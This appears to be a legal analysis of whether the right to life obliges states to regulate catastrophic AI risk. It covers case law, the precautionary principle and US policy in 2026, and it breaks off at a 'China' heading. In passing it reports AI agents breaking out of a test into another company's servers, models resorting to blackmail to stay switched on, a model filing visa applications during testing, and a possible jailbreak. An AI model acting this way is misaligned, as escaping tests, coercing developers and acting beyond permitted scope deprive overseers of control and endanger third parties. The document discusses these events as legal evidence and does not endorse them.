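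The Human Rights Committee has been as cautious about nuclear weapons. In E.W. et al. v. the Netherlands (1993), 6,588 people complained about Dutch plans to host American cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. They feared that the missiles would make their country a target and draw it into a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to abolish missiles of this type. The Committee held that neither preparing to deploy the missiles nor deploying them made the complainants victims, because their right to life was not under imminent threat. It added that its complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament.

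Bordes and Temeharo v. France (1996) came closer to the Italian case. Two residents of Tahiti complained when France resumed underground nuclear tests at the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in 1995. They argued that the tests would further weaken the atolls' rock and might release radioactive material into the sea and the food chain. The Committee required them to show that the tests had already affected their rights or were about to. It noted that scientists disagreed sharply about the geology and said it could not settle the dispute, so the complaint failed. The Committee repeated in the same decision that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life, but the seriousness of a possible disaster was evidently not enough to make the residents victims.

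The Committee decided both nuclear complaints long before it wrote paragraph 7, so a complainant today would argue that "reasonably foreseeable" has replaced "imminent". That argument is only partly convincing, because paragraph 7 is about when a state has a duty, while the Optional Protocol, which governs complaints, still requires a victim. A state could therefore breach its duty to protect life from a foreseeable disaster before anyone is close enough to the danger to complain to the Committee.

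### Individuals and associations

The European Court relaxed the victim requirement for associations, though not for individuals, in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (2024). Four older women and an association of more than two thousand older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They had evidence that heatwaves are especially deadly for women of their age.

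The Court held that, to complain, an individual must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection that the state has failed to provide. It called this threshold especially high, since climate change affects everybody to some degree and almost anyone could otherwise complain. It accepted that heatwaves had made the four women's lives worse, but did not think the women met the threshold.

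The association's complaint succeeded, although its members' individual complaints had failed. An association can complain about climate change if it is lawfully established, works to defend people's rights against the threat, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any member would count as a victim. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, but did not decide whether the right to life applied.

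Five associations from the Land of Fires sought standing on the same basis. The European Court of Human Rights refused, because an association has no life or health to lose and its members could have complained themselves. It said the Swiss ruling depended on special features of climate change, which is a common concern of humankind and requires sharing burdens between generations. Judge Frédéric Krenc found it hard to see why the reasons for admitting associations in climate cases would not also apply to complex, widespread pollution. Sommardal agrees that the distinction can be artificial, and notes that much of the law behind the Swiss ruling was about the environment in general. In the Italian judgment, the Court mentioned that there could be other "special considerations", so an association concerned with a different worldwide danger might still be heard, but it would have to show why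 its case was exceptional.

### What made the difference

| Case | Where the danger was | Evidence of danger | Harm by the time of the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öneryıldız | One rubbish tip | Official expert report, later confirmed | 39 deaths | Violation of the right to life |
| Cannavacciuolo | Ninety listed municipalities | Parliamentary reports and cancer studies | Higher cancer rates, no proof for individuals | Violation for residents of listed areas |
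| Balmer-Schafroth and Athanassoglou | Two power stations | Residents' claims, which the government rejected | None | No right to a court hearing |
| E.W. | A planned missile base | General fear of nuclear war | None | Inadmissible |
| Bordes and Temeharo | Two atolls | Claims that scientists disputed | None proven | Inadmissible |
| KlimaSeniorinnen | Worldwide | Scientific consensus | Harm from heatwaves | Individuals refused, association successful |

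A known site helps a claim, but it does not by itself explain why some claims succeeded and others failed. The people near Mühleberg lost even though they lived close to a known plant. They had no warning that the authorities had accepted or could not reasonably reject, and no sign that the danger had begun to hurt people. The number of complainants made no difference, since one man won against Turkey and 6,588 people lost against the Netherlands.

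These bodies looked mainly at whether the danger was specific and already present. None of them named a probability at which a risk becomes "real", or multiplied the chance of a disaster by the number of people it might kill. This approach keeps courts out of arguments they are badly equipped to settle, and leaves elected governments to decide which large, unlikely risks are worth taking. But a disaster with no early victims may not meet the threshold until it has happened.

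It remains unclear whether past harm is strictly necessary. Suppose Mr Öneryıldız had complained in 1992, relying on the experts' report, while his family was still alive. On the Court's reasoning, he should have won, because the danger was already real and immediate, the city knew about it, and he lived beside the tip. A credible official warning about a specific danger would then be enough without any deaths, at least for the people living next to the danger.

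## Whether catastrophic AI risk is foreseeable in law

The experts at Ümraniye could identify the gas, the site and the people who lived beside it. The evidence available to a government that hosts frontier AI developers is more mixed. It includes test results, incidents and warnings from eminent scientists, but other eminent scientists think the worst fears are far-fetched. Claimants who want to show that a catastrophe was foreseeable can argue both that the law demands less certainty when the possible harm is enormous and that the evidence for some dangers already meets the ordinary standard.

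Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the main argument for demanding less certainty. The three law professors, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, write about human extinction. They concede that scientists do not agree on how likely AI is to cause it, and argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI anyway. Their argument has four premises:

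1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies outside environmental law.
2. The right to life includes it.
3. States must therefore regulate AI development before anyone has proven that it could end in catastrophe.
4. States owe this duty to people in other countries as well as to their own.

### Precaution outside environmental law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments agreed not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. During the climate negotiations a year earlier, Vanuatu's ambassador had said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait.

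People who fear extinction by AI have the same problem, but the science is less settled. Druzin and colleagues distinguish dangers that scientists accept but cannot quantify from dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the second group and argue that precaution applies to disputed dangers too.

There is good evidence that the precautionary principle has spread. States have written it into treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety lets governments take provisional measures when the science is insufficient. The best precedent for AI is probably a European Union case about medicines, because it shows that a court can extend the principle to a new field by its own reasoning. The EU treaty mentioned precaution only for the environment, but the EU's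 General Court held that the principle also covers health and consumer safety.

Other authorities are more cautious, and Druzin and colleagues cite them fairly, though mostly in footnotes. In 2006 a WTO panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a "trend" towards making it customary. The scholar Arie Trouwborst, who reads the principle as requiring action, thinks general international law still restricts it to the environment.

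The authors also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. They argue that if precaution was always meant to protect people, it should protect them from software as well as pollution. This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it doesn't show that they have done so. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was the first binding treaty on the subject, and the authors themselves complain that it does not specifically address extinction. The first premise is therefore well supported for health and the environment, but is still only a proposal for AI.

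### Precaution and the right to life

The Human Rights Committee uses the word "should" in General Comment 36's sentence on precaution, which concerns the environment. The Inter-American Court used stronger language in OC-23/17. As Druzin and colleagues quote it, the court said that states "must act in keeping with the precautionary principle" to protect the right to life from possible serious and irreversible environmental damage, even without scientific certainty. So for states under that court's authority, precaution is part of the duty to protect life, at least where the danger comes through the environment.

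The same court has since applied precaution in a contested case. In a judgment published in March 2025, it held Ecuador responsible for violating the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples living in voluntary isolation in the Amazon. According to Opinio Juris' *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle in the Tagaeri and Taromenane* (2025), the court treated precaution as an obligation that judges can enforce, whereas earlier it had mainly been an aid to interpreting other duties. Völkerrechtsblog (2025) calls this "uncharted legal territory". The judgment is a real advance for claimants, but it concerned two identifiable groups in a known territory. Their survival depended on limits to mining, drilling and logging there, and it was clear without a new theory how outsiders could endanger them.

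European judges have been more willing to apply the precautionary principle in cases about private and family life. In Tătar v. Romania (2009), they relied on it in finding that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess an industrial risk or inform the public about it. Strasbourg Observers reports that in L.F. and Others v. Italy, a pollution case from May 2025, the Court applied the principle flexibly, found a violation of the same right, and declined to examine the complaint about the right to life. Judge Serghides dissented from the decision not to examine that complaint. The Court's practice is not yet consistent, since the Land of Fires judgment, four months earlier, had taken a precautionary approach to the right to life.

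To extend their argument from pollution to AI, Druzin and colleagues rely on the rule that courts should interpret rights in a way that makes them effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, who told the Human Rights Committee in 2016 that states must deal with the causes of violations, because intervening at the last minute is like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The argument is attractive, because a right to life is defective if it gives no protection against the one event that would kill everybody. However, effectiveness is a reason to read an existing duty generously, and it is not evidence that a disputed danger exists.

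The paper cites Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about rising seas, to show that the Committee will consider threats ten to fifteen years away. The case is weaker support than the paper suggests. The Committee did consider the threat, but the islanders lost on the right to life because a majority thought that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect them or, if necessary, move them. A source state could make the same argument about any AI danger that is some years away, and claimants would have to answer that the world's population cannot be relocated.

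The paper covers people abroad in a single paragraph, which cites General Comment 36 and OC-23/17 and concludes that the cross-border principle "clearly" covers AI. "Clearly" is too strong given the Strasbourg climate ruling and the American objections. The argument is much stronger as an account of what a state owes its own residents, who don't have to establish jurisdiction from abroad.

### Whether precaution requires action

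Even if precaution applies to AI, it may only give governments permission to act. On this weak reading, a state may restrict a product before the evidence is conclusive. If a source state bans the export of a frontier model and a trading partner objects that most experts consider it safe, the source state could cite a WTO ruling on asbestos that allows governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. But this permission does not help a claimant who is trying to make an unwilling government regulate.

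Antônio Cançado Trindade, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, thought precaution could be understood in a strong sense, as an obligation to act despite inconclusive evidence. The seabed chamber's 2011 opinion gives this idea some legal detail. It held that when a state sponsors a company exploring the deep seabed, the state's due diligence extends to cases where the science is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards such indications has failed to take due care. The situation is quite like frontier AI, since private companies were entering a poorly understood field under the supervision of particular governments. But the opinion interpreted obligations that states had accepted under the law of the sea, and no comparable regime exists for AI.

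The most demanding version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry on the dangerous activity. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) took this approach, providing that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harms. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that dumping would not be hazardous. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI developers. One reason they give, taken from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, is that the party creating the danger may hold most of the information about it.

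That reason fits AI well, because a family in Nairobi can't test an unreleased model and its government probably can't either. But the authors want to keep AI products off the market until the potential adverse effects "are fully understood", and nobody fully understands any frontier model. Taken literally, their rule would forbid all frontier models, including those that have been in use for years without causing any deaths. The rule also lacks legal support. In Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010), the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. The authors acknowledge the ruling and concede that their version of the approach has not yet gained enough international support.

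More modestly, a court could require the source state to produce the information that it and its developers hold, and draw inferences against it if it refuses. According to *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025), the European Court lowered the burden of proof on causation in the Land of Fires case. Verfassungsblog (2025) regards this change as the decisive reason the right to life applied. The Italian residents still had to show that dangerous waste was present. For AI, the equivalent might be a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, after which the government would have to explain why people were nevertheless safe.

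### The costs of caution

Critics of precaution object that safety measures also harm people. John McGinnis, a law professor whose work Druzin and colleagues discuss at length, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are substantial and certain, whereas there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. Castro and McLaughlin, writing for a technology policy institute in 2019, warned that precaution would slow innovation and weaken growth. The most influential objection, from Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that a precautionary principle requiring regulators to avoid every serious possible harm gives them no guidance, because it forbids both regulation, which can itself do harm, and inaction.

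The authors reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety, and a regulator can look for it without first proving that safety is worth more than the innovation it delays. They also cite Sunstein himself, who accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and favours a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. So his book doesn't support those who cite it against all precaution about AI extinction.

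The reply works against a demand for proof that the benefits of safety outweigh its harms, but those harms still matter. If AI speeds up vaccine development, people will die because of a long delay, and the right to life protects them as well. The authors answer that no legitimate aim could justify a loss of control that ended in human extinction. This is true but doesn't settle much, because governments are deciding whether to accept some chance of that outcome, and they accept small chances of terrible outcomes whenever they license a nuclear reactor or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

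McGinnis's advice to wait assumes that useful knowledge will arrive before the disaster. This seems reasonable for cyberattacks, since small ones usually precede large ones. The authors doubt that it holds for a system that humans can no longer control, where the first failure might leave no chance to learn from it. However, regulators now know much more than they did when McGinnis wrote, so waiting has become harder to justify by his own reasoning.

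### What Washington wrote in 2023

In 2023, some advocates of AI regulation argued more directly that the United States had admitted in writing that it knew about the danger. In that year's update to its national strategic plan for AI research, the White House listed among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The government also knew that OpenAI and other companies were trying to build AGI. The advocates concluded that it could foresee deaths from AGI and had a duty under the ICCPR to regulate the companies.

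The same argument was meant to satisfy the stricter test of a real and immediate risk. It dated the duty from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when ordinary people and policymakers began to see AGI as a real possibility. This is the weakest step, because a danger doesn't become more real when more people take it seriously.

The sentence in the strategic plan is useful evidence, but weaker than its advocates hoped. The Turkish experts had described how the gas would form and what was missing from the site, whereas the White House mentioned a long-term possibility in a document about research priorities, without saying how or when it might happen, or how likely it was. A court could infer that the government had heard of the danger and did not consider it absurd, but hardly that it knew of a specific threat to anyone's life.

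In January 2025 a new US administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI and began removing policies it considered barriers to American innovation. Such a change of policy does not by itself make a danger unforeseeable in law, because the state is the same party to the ICCPR whoever governs it, and what officials learned under one president still counts under the next. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned illegal waste dumping, the evidence included reports from a series of parliamentary commissions between 1995 and 2018. In 1998 one commission asked for research into whether the dumping was causing cancer, and six years later a prosecutor told another that there were still no such studies of the illegal practices. Italy changed governments many times in that period, but what the state had learned under earlier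 governments still counted.

A new government may reach a different conclusion about the risk, since the test is what a state ought to know on the evidence available at the time. If better research had shown that the fears of 2023 were mistaken, the United States could rely on it. But the stated reason for the policy change in 2025 was that earlier policies obstructed innovation. That is an opinion about the drawbacks of regulation, and it does not change the evidence of danger.

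The same administration later acted on a more specific fear. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) describes how a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shortly after their release in June 2026. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could unlock offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government eventually lifted the restrictions. Even if officials were wrong about that model, a government that has restricted an AI product because of what it might do to computer systems can't easily claim that it never foresaw such a danger. For cyberattacks, the directive is better evidence of knowledge than the sentence from 2023.

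### The evidence in late 2026

"Catastrophic AI risk" covers several dangers, and the evidence for them is very uneven. In February, a large group of independent experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is a useful starting point.

The case for foreseeability is strongest for cyberattacks on essential services. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, criminals and groups with links to governments already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and entered the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* that Anthropic, Meta and others have disclosed similar incidents. Breaking into a software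 platform does not prove that an agent will cause deaths, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. But a harm can be "reasonably foreseeable" without being probable, and a government that had read these disclosures would have difficulty arguing that a lethal attack on a hospital or power grid was unforeseeable.

The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to make such weapons. Claimants would emphasise that the warning came from the companies, which have no commercial interest in frightening their customers. A source state would reply that the tests did not establish that the models would help, and it could cite the best experiment so far. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices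 to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet, and both groups attempted laboratory work relevant to making a virus. On the main measure, the AI group did not do significantly better.

This is good evidence and deserves more weight than a computer simulation, because laboratory work requires practical skills that people may not pick up from a chatbot. Still, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about later models. It is also weak evidence about how much any model could help a trained biologist. At present a court could reasonably find that AI help with a pathogen is foreseeable in general, while doubting that any particular model has made an attack much more likely. The duty to investigate seems clearer here than a duty to prohibit.

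The most disputed danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report*, written before the summer's incidents, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways, and that informed people disagreed about how likely loss of control was. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* notes that published tests from more than one developer have found models resorting to something like blackmail. It also reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in a preliminary report that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the understanding needed to govern it.

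Developers have rated the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as low for their own models. Such a rating gives a government some basis for not treating the danger as urgent, much as the Swiss government could rely on its own assessment of the Mühleberg reactor. But the company is also admitting, against its own interest, that the risk is not zero. A careful government would want someone with no financial stake in the company to check the rating.

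Surveys and forecasts don't resolve the matter. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also cite two forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the forecast covers only whether the technology will arrive. Still, a judge would find no agreed probability of extinction. Under existing case law, extinction through loss of control would probably not count as a real and immediate risk. Whether it counts as a reasonably foreseeable threat depends on whether the strong reading of precaution is correct.

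### The High Commissioner's warning

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared the fear of some in the industry that advanced AI might be an "existential risk to humanity" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). In his view, a system is "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test or tries to blackmail its developers into leaving it switched on. He called on countries that host AI or are part of its supply chains to agree on red lines, and he wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

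Türk's warning relied on the worries of people in the industry and offered no technical findings of his own, so it is not equivalent to the Ümraniye report, although claimants will be tempted to treat it that way. Farge, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*, reports that the risks his office named included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, which are serious, but most of them fall well short of extinction. Türk also did not say that any state had breached the right to life, and neither he nor the Council can bind a state. The United States has a political reason to discount his opinion as well, since it opposed his second term (Michael West Media, *AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026).

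The speech does matter for what governments ought to know. A senior UN official publicly told the states that host AI developers that the danger might be existential and that they should act together. Since then, a host government can dispute the warning but can't plausibly claim it was never warned. The speech also fits a broader legal position. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, Türk's office had published a report in June that centred on due diligence and covered states' human rights obligations throughout the life of an AI system.

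### One per cent of eight billion

People who worry about extinction often multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. Suppose that developing a certain AI system carries a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths. The 1% is an assumption for easy arithmetic, and no court or scientific body has found it. If it were right, anyone who ranks problems by expected deaths would put this one near the top, even though the system would most likely kill nobody.

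In right-to-life cases, courts consider what the state owed each complainant, rather than multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it could kill, because a human right belongs to each person separately. If a complainant has a 1% chance of dying, her claim is no stronger when everyone else on earth faces the same danger. This is why 6,588 complainants did no better against Dutch nuclear missiles than one would have done. Judges also have a practical reason not to multiply. With 8 billion potential victims, even a tiny probability gives a large expected death toll, so the result would depend almost entirely on the probability estimate, which has the weakest evidence behind it.

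The claimants may not need the multiplication. If a licensed activity gave each person living nearby a 1% chance of being killed, few people would call the danger trivial, and an ordinary court could find it serious without considering the rest of humanity. But the 1% would be hard to prove. An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve fails because many valves have failed, but there is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability of one. An expert who says "1%" is reporting a degree of belief, perhaps a well-informed one, and another expert with the same evidence may say 0.01% or 20%.

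Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size is still useful outside court. A government choosing between safety programmes should consider how many people each might save, and it would be strange to treat a danger to one village as equal in importance to a danger to the whole species. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have argued on these grounds that even a small probability of extinction deserves a lot of attention. That seems right as advice to a government, but a court cannot use it to determine when a government's failure to follow the advice has violated a particular person's rights.

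### Harms that are already happening

Domino and Weedon object to the emphasis on catastrophe, arguing that warnings about runaway systems and extinction draw attention away from what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They say companies and officials treat risk as something inside the model, which makes it a technical problem for the companies' own experts. As a result, questions about who is accountable and what the injured person can obtain get less attention. They cite news coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion, which described a rogue or out-of-control AI even though people had made several of the design and configuration decisions that contributed to the intrusion.

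Much of this criticism is sound, and part of it supports a human rights claim. Such a claim is directed at a government, requires an account of what officials knew and did, and leads to a remedy if it succeeds. It doesn't let anyone blame the model. But the rest of the criticism applies especially to a claim about extinction, because no one has been injured yet and the claim depends heavily on the developers' own tests and predictions. If lawyers and human rights bodies spend their limited time on it, a worker wrongly dismissed by an algorithm may wait longer for help.

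The two concerns need not compete as much as the criticism implies. In the same speech, Türk raised AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment alongside the existential risk. Independent inspection of developers could also reveal both kinds of problem. States invented precaution to protect people who have not yet been hurt, so a rule that always put present victims first would exclude the people it was meant for. For a first test case, however, a lawyer would be wise to follow the critics and choose a danger that has already injured someone, such as an attack on a hospital.

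## What a state must do once the duty applies

If a court hearing the hospital case accepts that the patients were within the source state's jurisdiction and that the government could have foreseen the attack, the claimants must still show that the government took too little care. The deaths alone don't prove this, because due diligence is a duty of conduct. A government that tested the model, found a fault and made the developer repair it may have done enough, even if the agent later found another way into the hospital.

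### How much care the risk calls for

In paragraph 21 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee asks for "reasonable positive measures" against foreseeable threats from private parties. Whether a measure is reasonable depends mainly on what the government knew or should have known, what it had the power to do, and how grave the danger was. A ministry that has read a test report showing that a model can break into hospital networks must do more than one that has heard only general warnings. The number of people at risk can also matter, because it affects how much a government should be willing to spend on a precaution that protects them all.

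A source state would rely on the rule that these measures must not impose disproportionate burdens. The Committee means burdens on the state, so a developer's compliance costs count only as far as the country shares them, such as through lost tax revenue or a lost lead over a rival. A government can plead cost here, although the Committee does not accept lack of money as a reason for doing less to protect people in custody.

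A state's plea that a measure costs too much is stronger for some measures than others. Stopping all frontier training for a year would be very expensive, and most judges would hesitate to find that the right to life required it. Passing an incident report to a foreign health ministry, however, costs almost nothing. Claimants would therefore do well to base their case on inexpensive measures that the government failed to take.

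### The Inter-American Court's list

OC-23/17 contains a checklist for dangers that cross borders, which General Comment 36 lacks. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights explains the duties one by one in its booklet on the opinion. Papantoniou (2018) points out in *Advisory Opinion on the Environment and Human Rights* that the court drew extensively on environmental treaties and case law. Applying the list to software therefore means arguing by analogy.

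Several of the duties concern prevention. A state must regulate activities that may cause significant damage, and the court counts damage as significant if it may violate the right to life or personal integrity. The state must also supervise those activities through independent bodies that can investigate and punish abuses, and do so more closely as the risk rises. Before it permits a risky project, it must require an impact assessment by independent experts under state supervision. The assessment must consider the project's effects together with those of existing and proposed projects.

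The source state needs a contingency plan in case prevention fails, and should draw it up with other states where appropriate. If damage occurs, the state must mitigate it immediately, using the best available science, even if the source of the pollution is still unknown.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also requires cooperation with affected states. Once a source state learns that a planned activity could cause significant damage across the border, it must notify the states at risk and give them all the relevant information. This duty covers private projects that the state authorises. The governments must then consult and negotiate in good faith, and the source state may not let the project go ahead during the talks. An affected state cannot veto the project, but if the talks fail, the two sides must turn to diplomacy or a court.

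The state owes its remaining duties to individuals. People within its jurisdiction can ask for information about possible environmental effects without explaining why they want it. The state may withhold some of this information if the law provides for it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The state must also give the public a chance to take part in decisions. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, people who may be affected by cross-border damage must also have access to the source state's courts, whatever their nationality and wherever they live.

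### The same duties applied to frontier AI

In the table, "text" means General Comment 36 covers the measure in general terms. "Analogy" means the Inter-American Court requires something similar for the environment. "Proposal" means the measure exceeds what either source requires.

| Duty | Measure for frontier AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Safety rules for developing, storing and using frontier models | Text for having a legal framework, proposal for any particular rule |
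| Supervise | Inspections and independent audits, or a licence that the state can withdraw | Text for supervision, proposal for licensing |
| Assess the impact | Tests for dangerous abilities before training, internal use and release | Analogy, with the exact timing a proposal |
| Plan for emergencies | Plans to shut down a model, and to keep hospitals running during a cyberattack | Text for cyberattacks, proposal for shutdown plans |
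| Mitigate | Stopping the agent, tracing its actions and helping the victims restore their systems | Analogy |
| Notify and consult | Prompt incident reports to affected states, and advance warning of dangerous models | Analogy for both, proposal for any common reporting system |
| Inform | Publishing test results, except details that would help an attacker | Analogy |
| Give remedies | Access to courts for foreign victims on the same terms as residents | Text for an effective remedy, analogy for equal access |

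The entry on emergencies has unusually direct support. In paragraph 26, the UN Human Rights Committee says states should have contingency plans for disasters such as hurricanes, radioactive accidents and "massive cyber-attacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The Committee adopted this in 2018 without autonomous AI agents in mind, but a hospital that loses its network has the same problem whether a person or an AI agent attacked it. Because the Committee wrote "should", this is one of its softer standards.

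The duty also covers models that a company uses only internally, because paragraph 22 applies to "all activities" with the required impact abroad, whether or not a product is on sale. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that an agent can do harm before release, so a rule that applied only at launch would have come too late.

The timing of assessments is harder. Developers often discover what a model can do only during or after training, whereas engineers can predict fairly well from a dam's plans which valley it will flood. A single assessment at the start would therefore miss a great deal. A sensible schedule would include one check before a large training run, others during it, and another before staff give the model access to the internet or to the company's own code. No human rights body has asked for that schedule, though it serves the same purpose as an assessment before construction.

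The ban on going ahead during consultations is hard to apply to AI. A model that could help start a pandemic threatens every country, rather than the two or three neighbours a canal might affect, and a developer can't wait while its government negotiates with all of them. Perhaps a standing international group could receive the warnings and respond within days. Some information would also have to stay confidential, since a full account of how a model breaks into hospital computer systems would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

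### The United States in December 2026

*Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (Slaughter and May, 2026) explains that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Federal policy consists mostly of executive orders, requests, and promises from companies.

A US executive order of 2 June invited developers to show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), published in July, cites two people who said the administration was nonetheless deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it gives approvals. If the report is right, the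 United States had something like a licensing system without published criteria, and a foreign government could hardly tell whether officials considered lives abroad.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

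1. The company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everything and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it should include models that the public never sees. But the government does not appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no single method of testing, so two companies could pass audits that tested quite different things. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal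 standards by 31 January 2027.

Incident reporting has come closest to becoming an obligation. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that one of Anthropic's models had submitted twenty visa applications to the State Department during testing, one in May and nineteen in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. No official processed the applications and nobody was in danger, but the first went unreported for about five months. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", but it did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

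The wording of that statement is discouraging for people abroad. The task force wanted Anthropic to help "the affected entities and any harmed Americans". A foreign hospital might count as an affected entity, but Americans were the only injured individuals the task force mentioned, and it did not ask anyone to inform foreign governments. Under OC-23/17, the source state itself would have to warn other states and give foreign victims the same access to justice as American ones.

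US supervision looks weak. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that tests AI models had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more influence and money. A claimant could cite the budget, because a government that spends so little on testing can't easily argue that more testing would be a disproportionate burden.

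State laws fill some of the gaps, and they count in the United States' favour because the ICCPR applies to every part of a federal state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines such a risk partly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, whether or not they are Californians. It doesn't require a licence or a warning to foreign governments, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit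 for reporting incidents. Slaughter and May mention Illinois rules on AI in recruitment, which do little for safety abroad, and report that Trump has issued orders attempting to limit the states' power to pass AI laws. A claimant could cite those orders against the United States if the federal government obstructed state laws without replacing them.

Congress had several stronger bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Together these proposals cover much of the table, although most of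 SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. The Democrats won both houses in November, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

A bill that hasn't passed protects nobody, but it may be evidence that a measure is feasible, because a government that calls the measure impossibly burdensome would have to explain why legislators from both parties, or even a developer, have proposed it. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or seriously injure more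 than 50 people. That threshold may make sense for an emergency power to halt a product, but it would be too high as a complete account of the duty to protect life. Article 6 protects each person, including the twenty who might die in an attack on one intensive care ward.

### China

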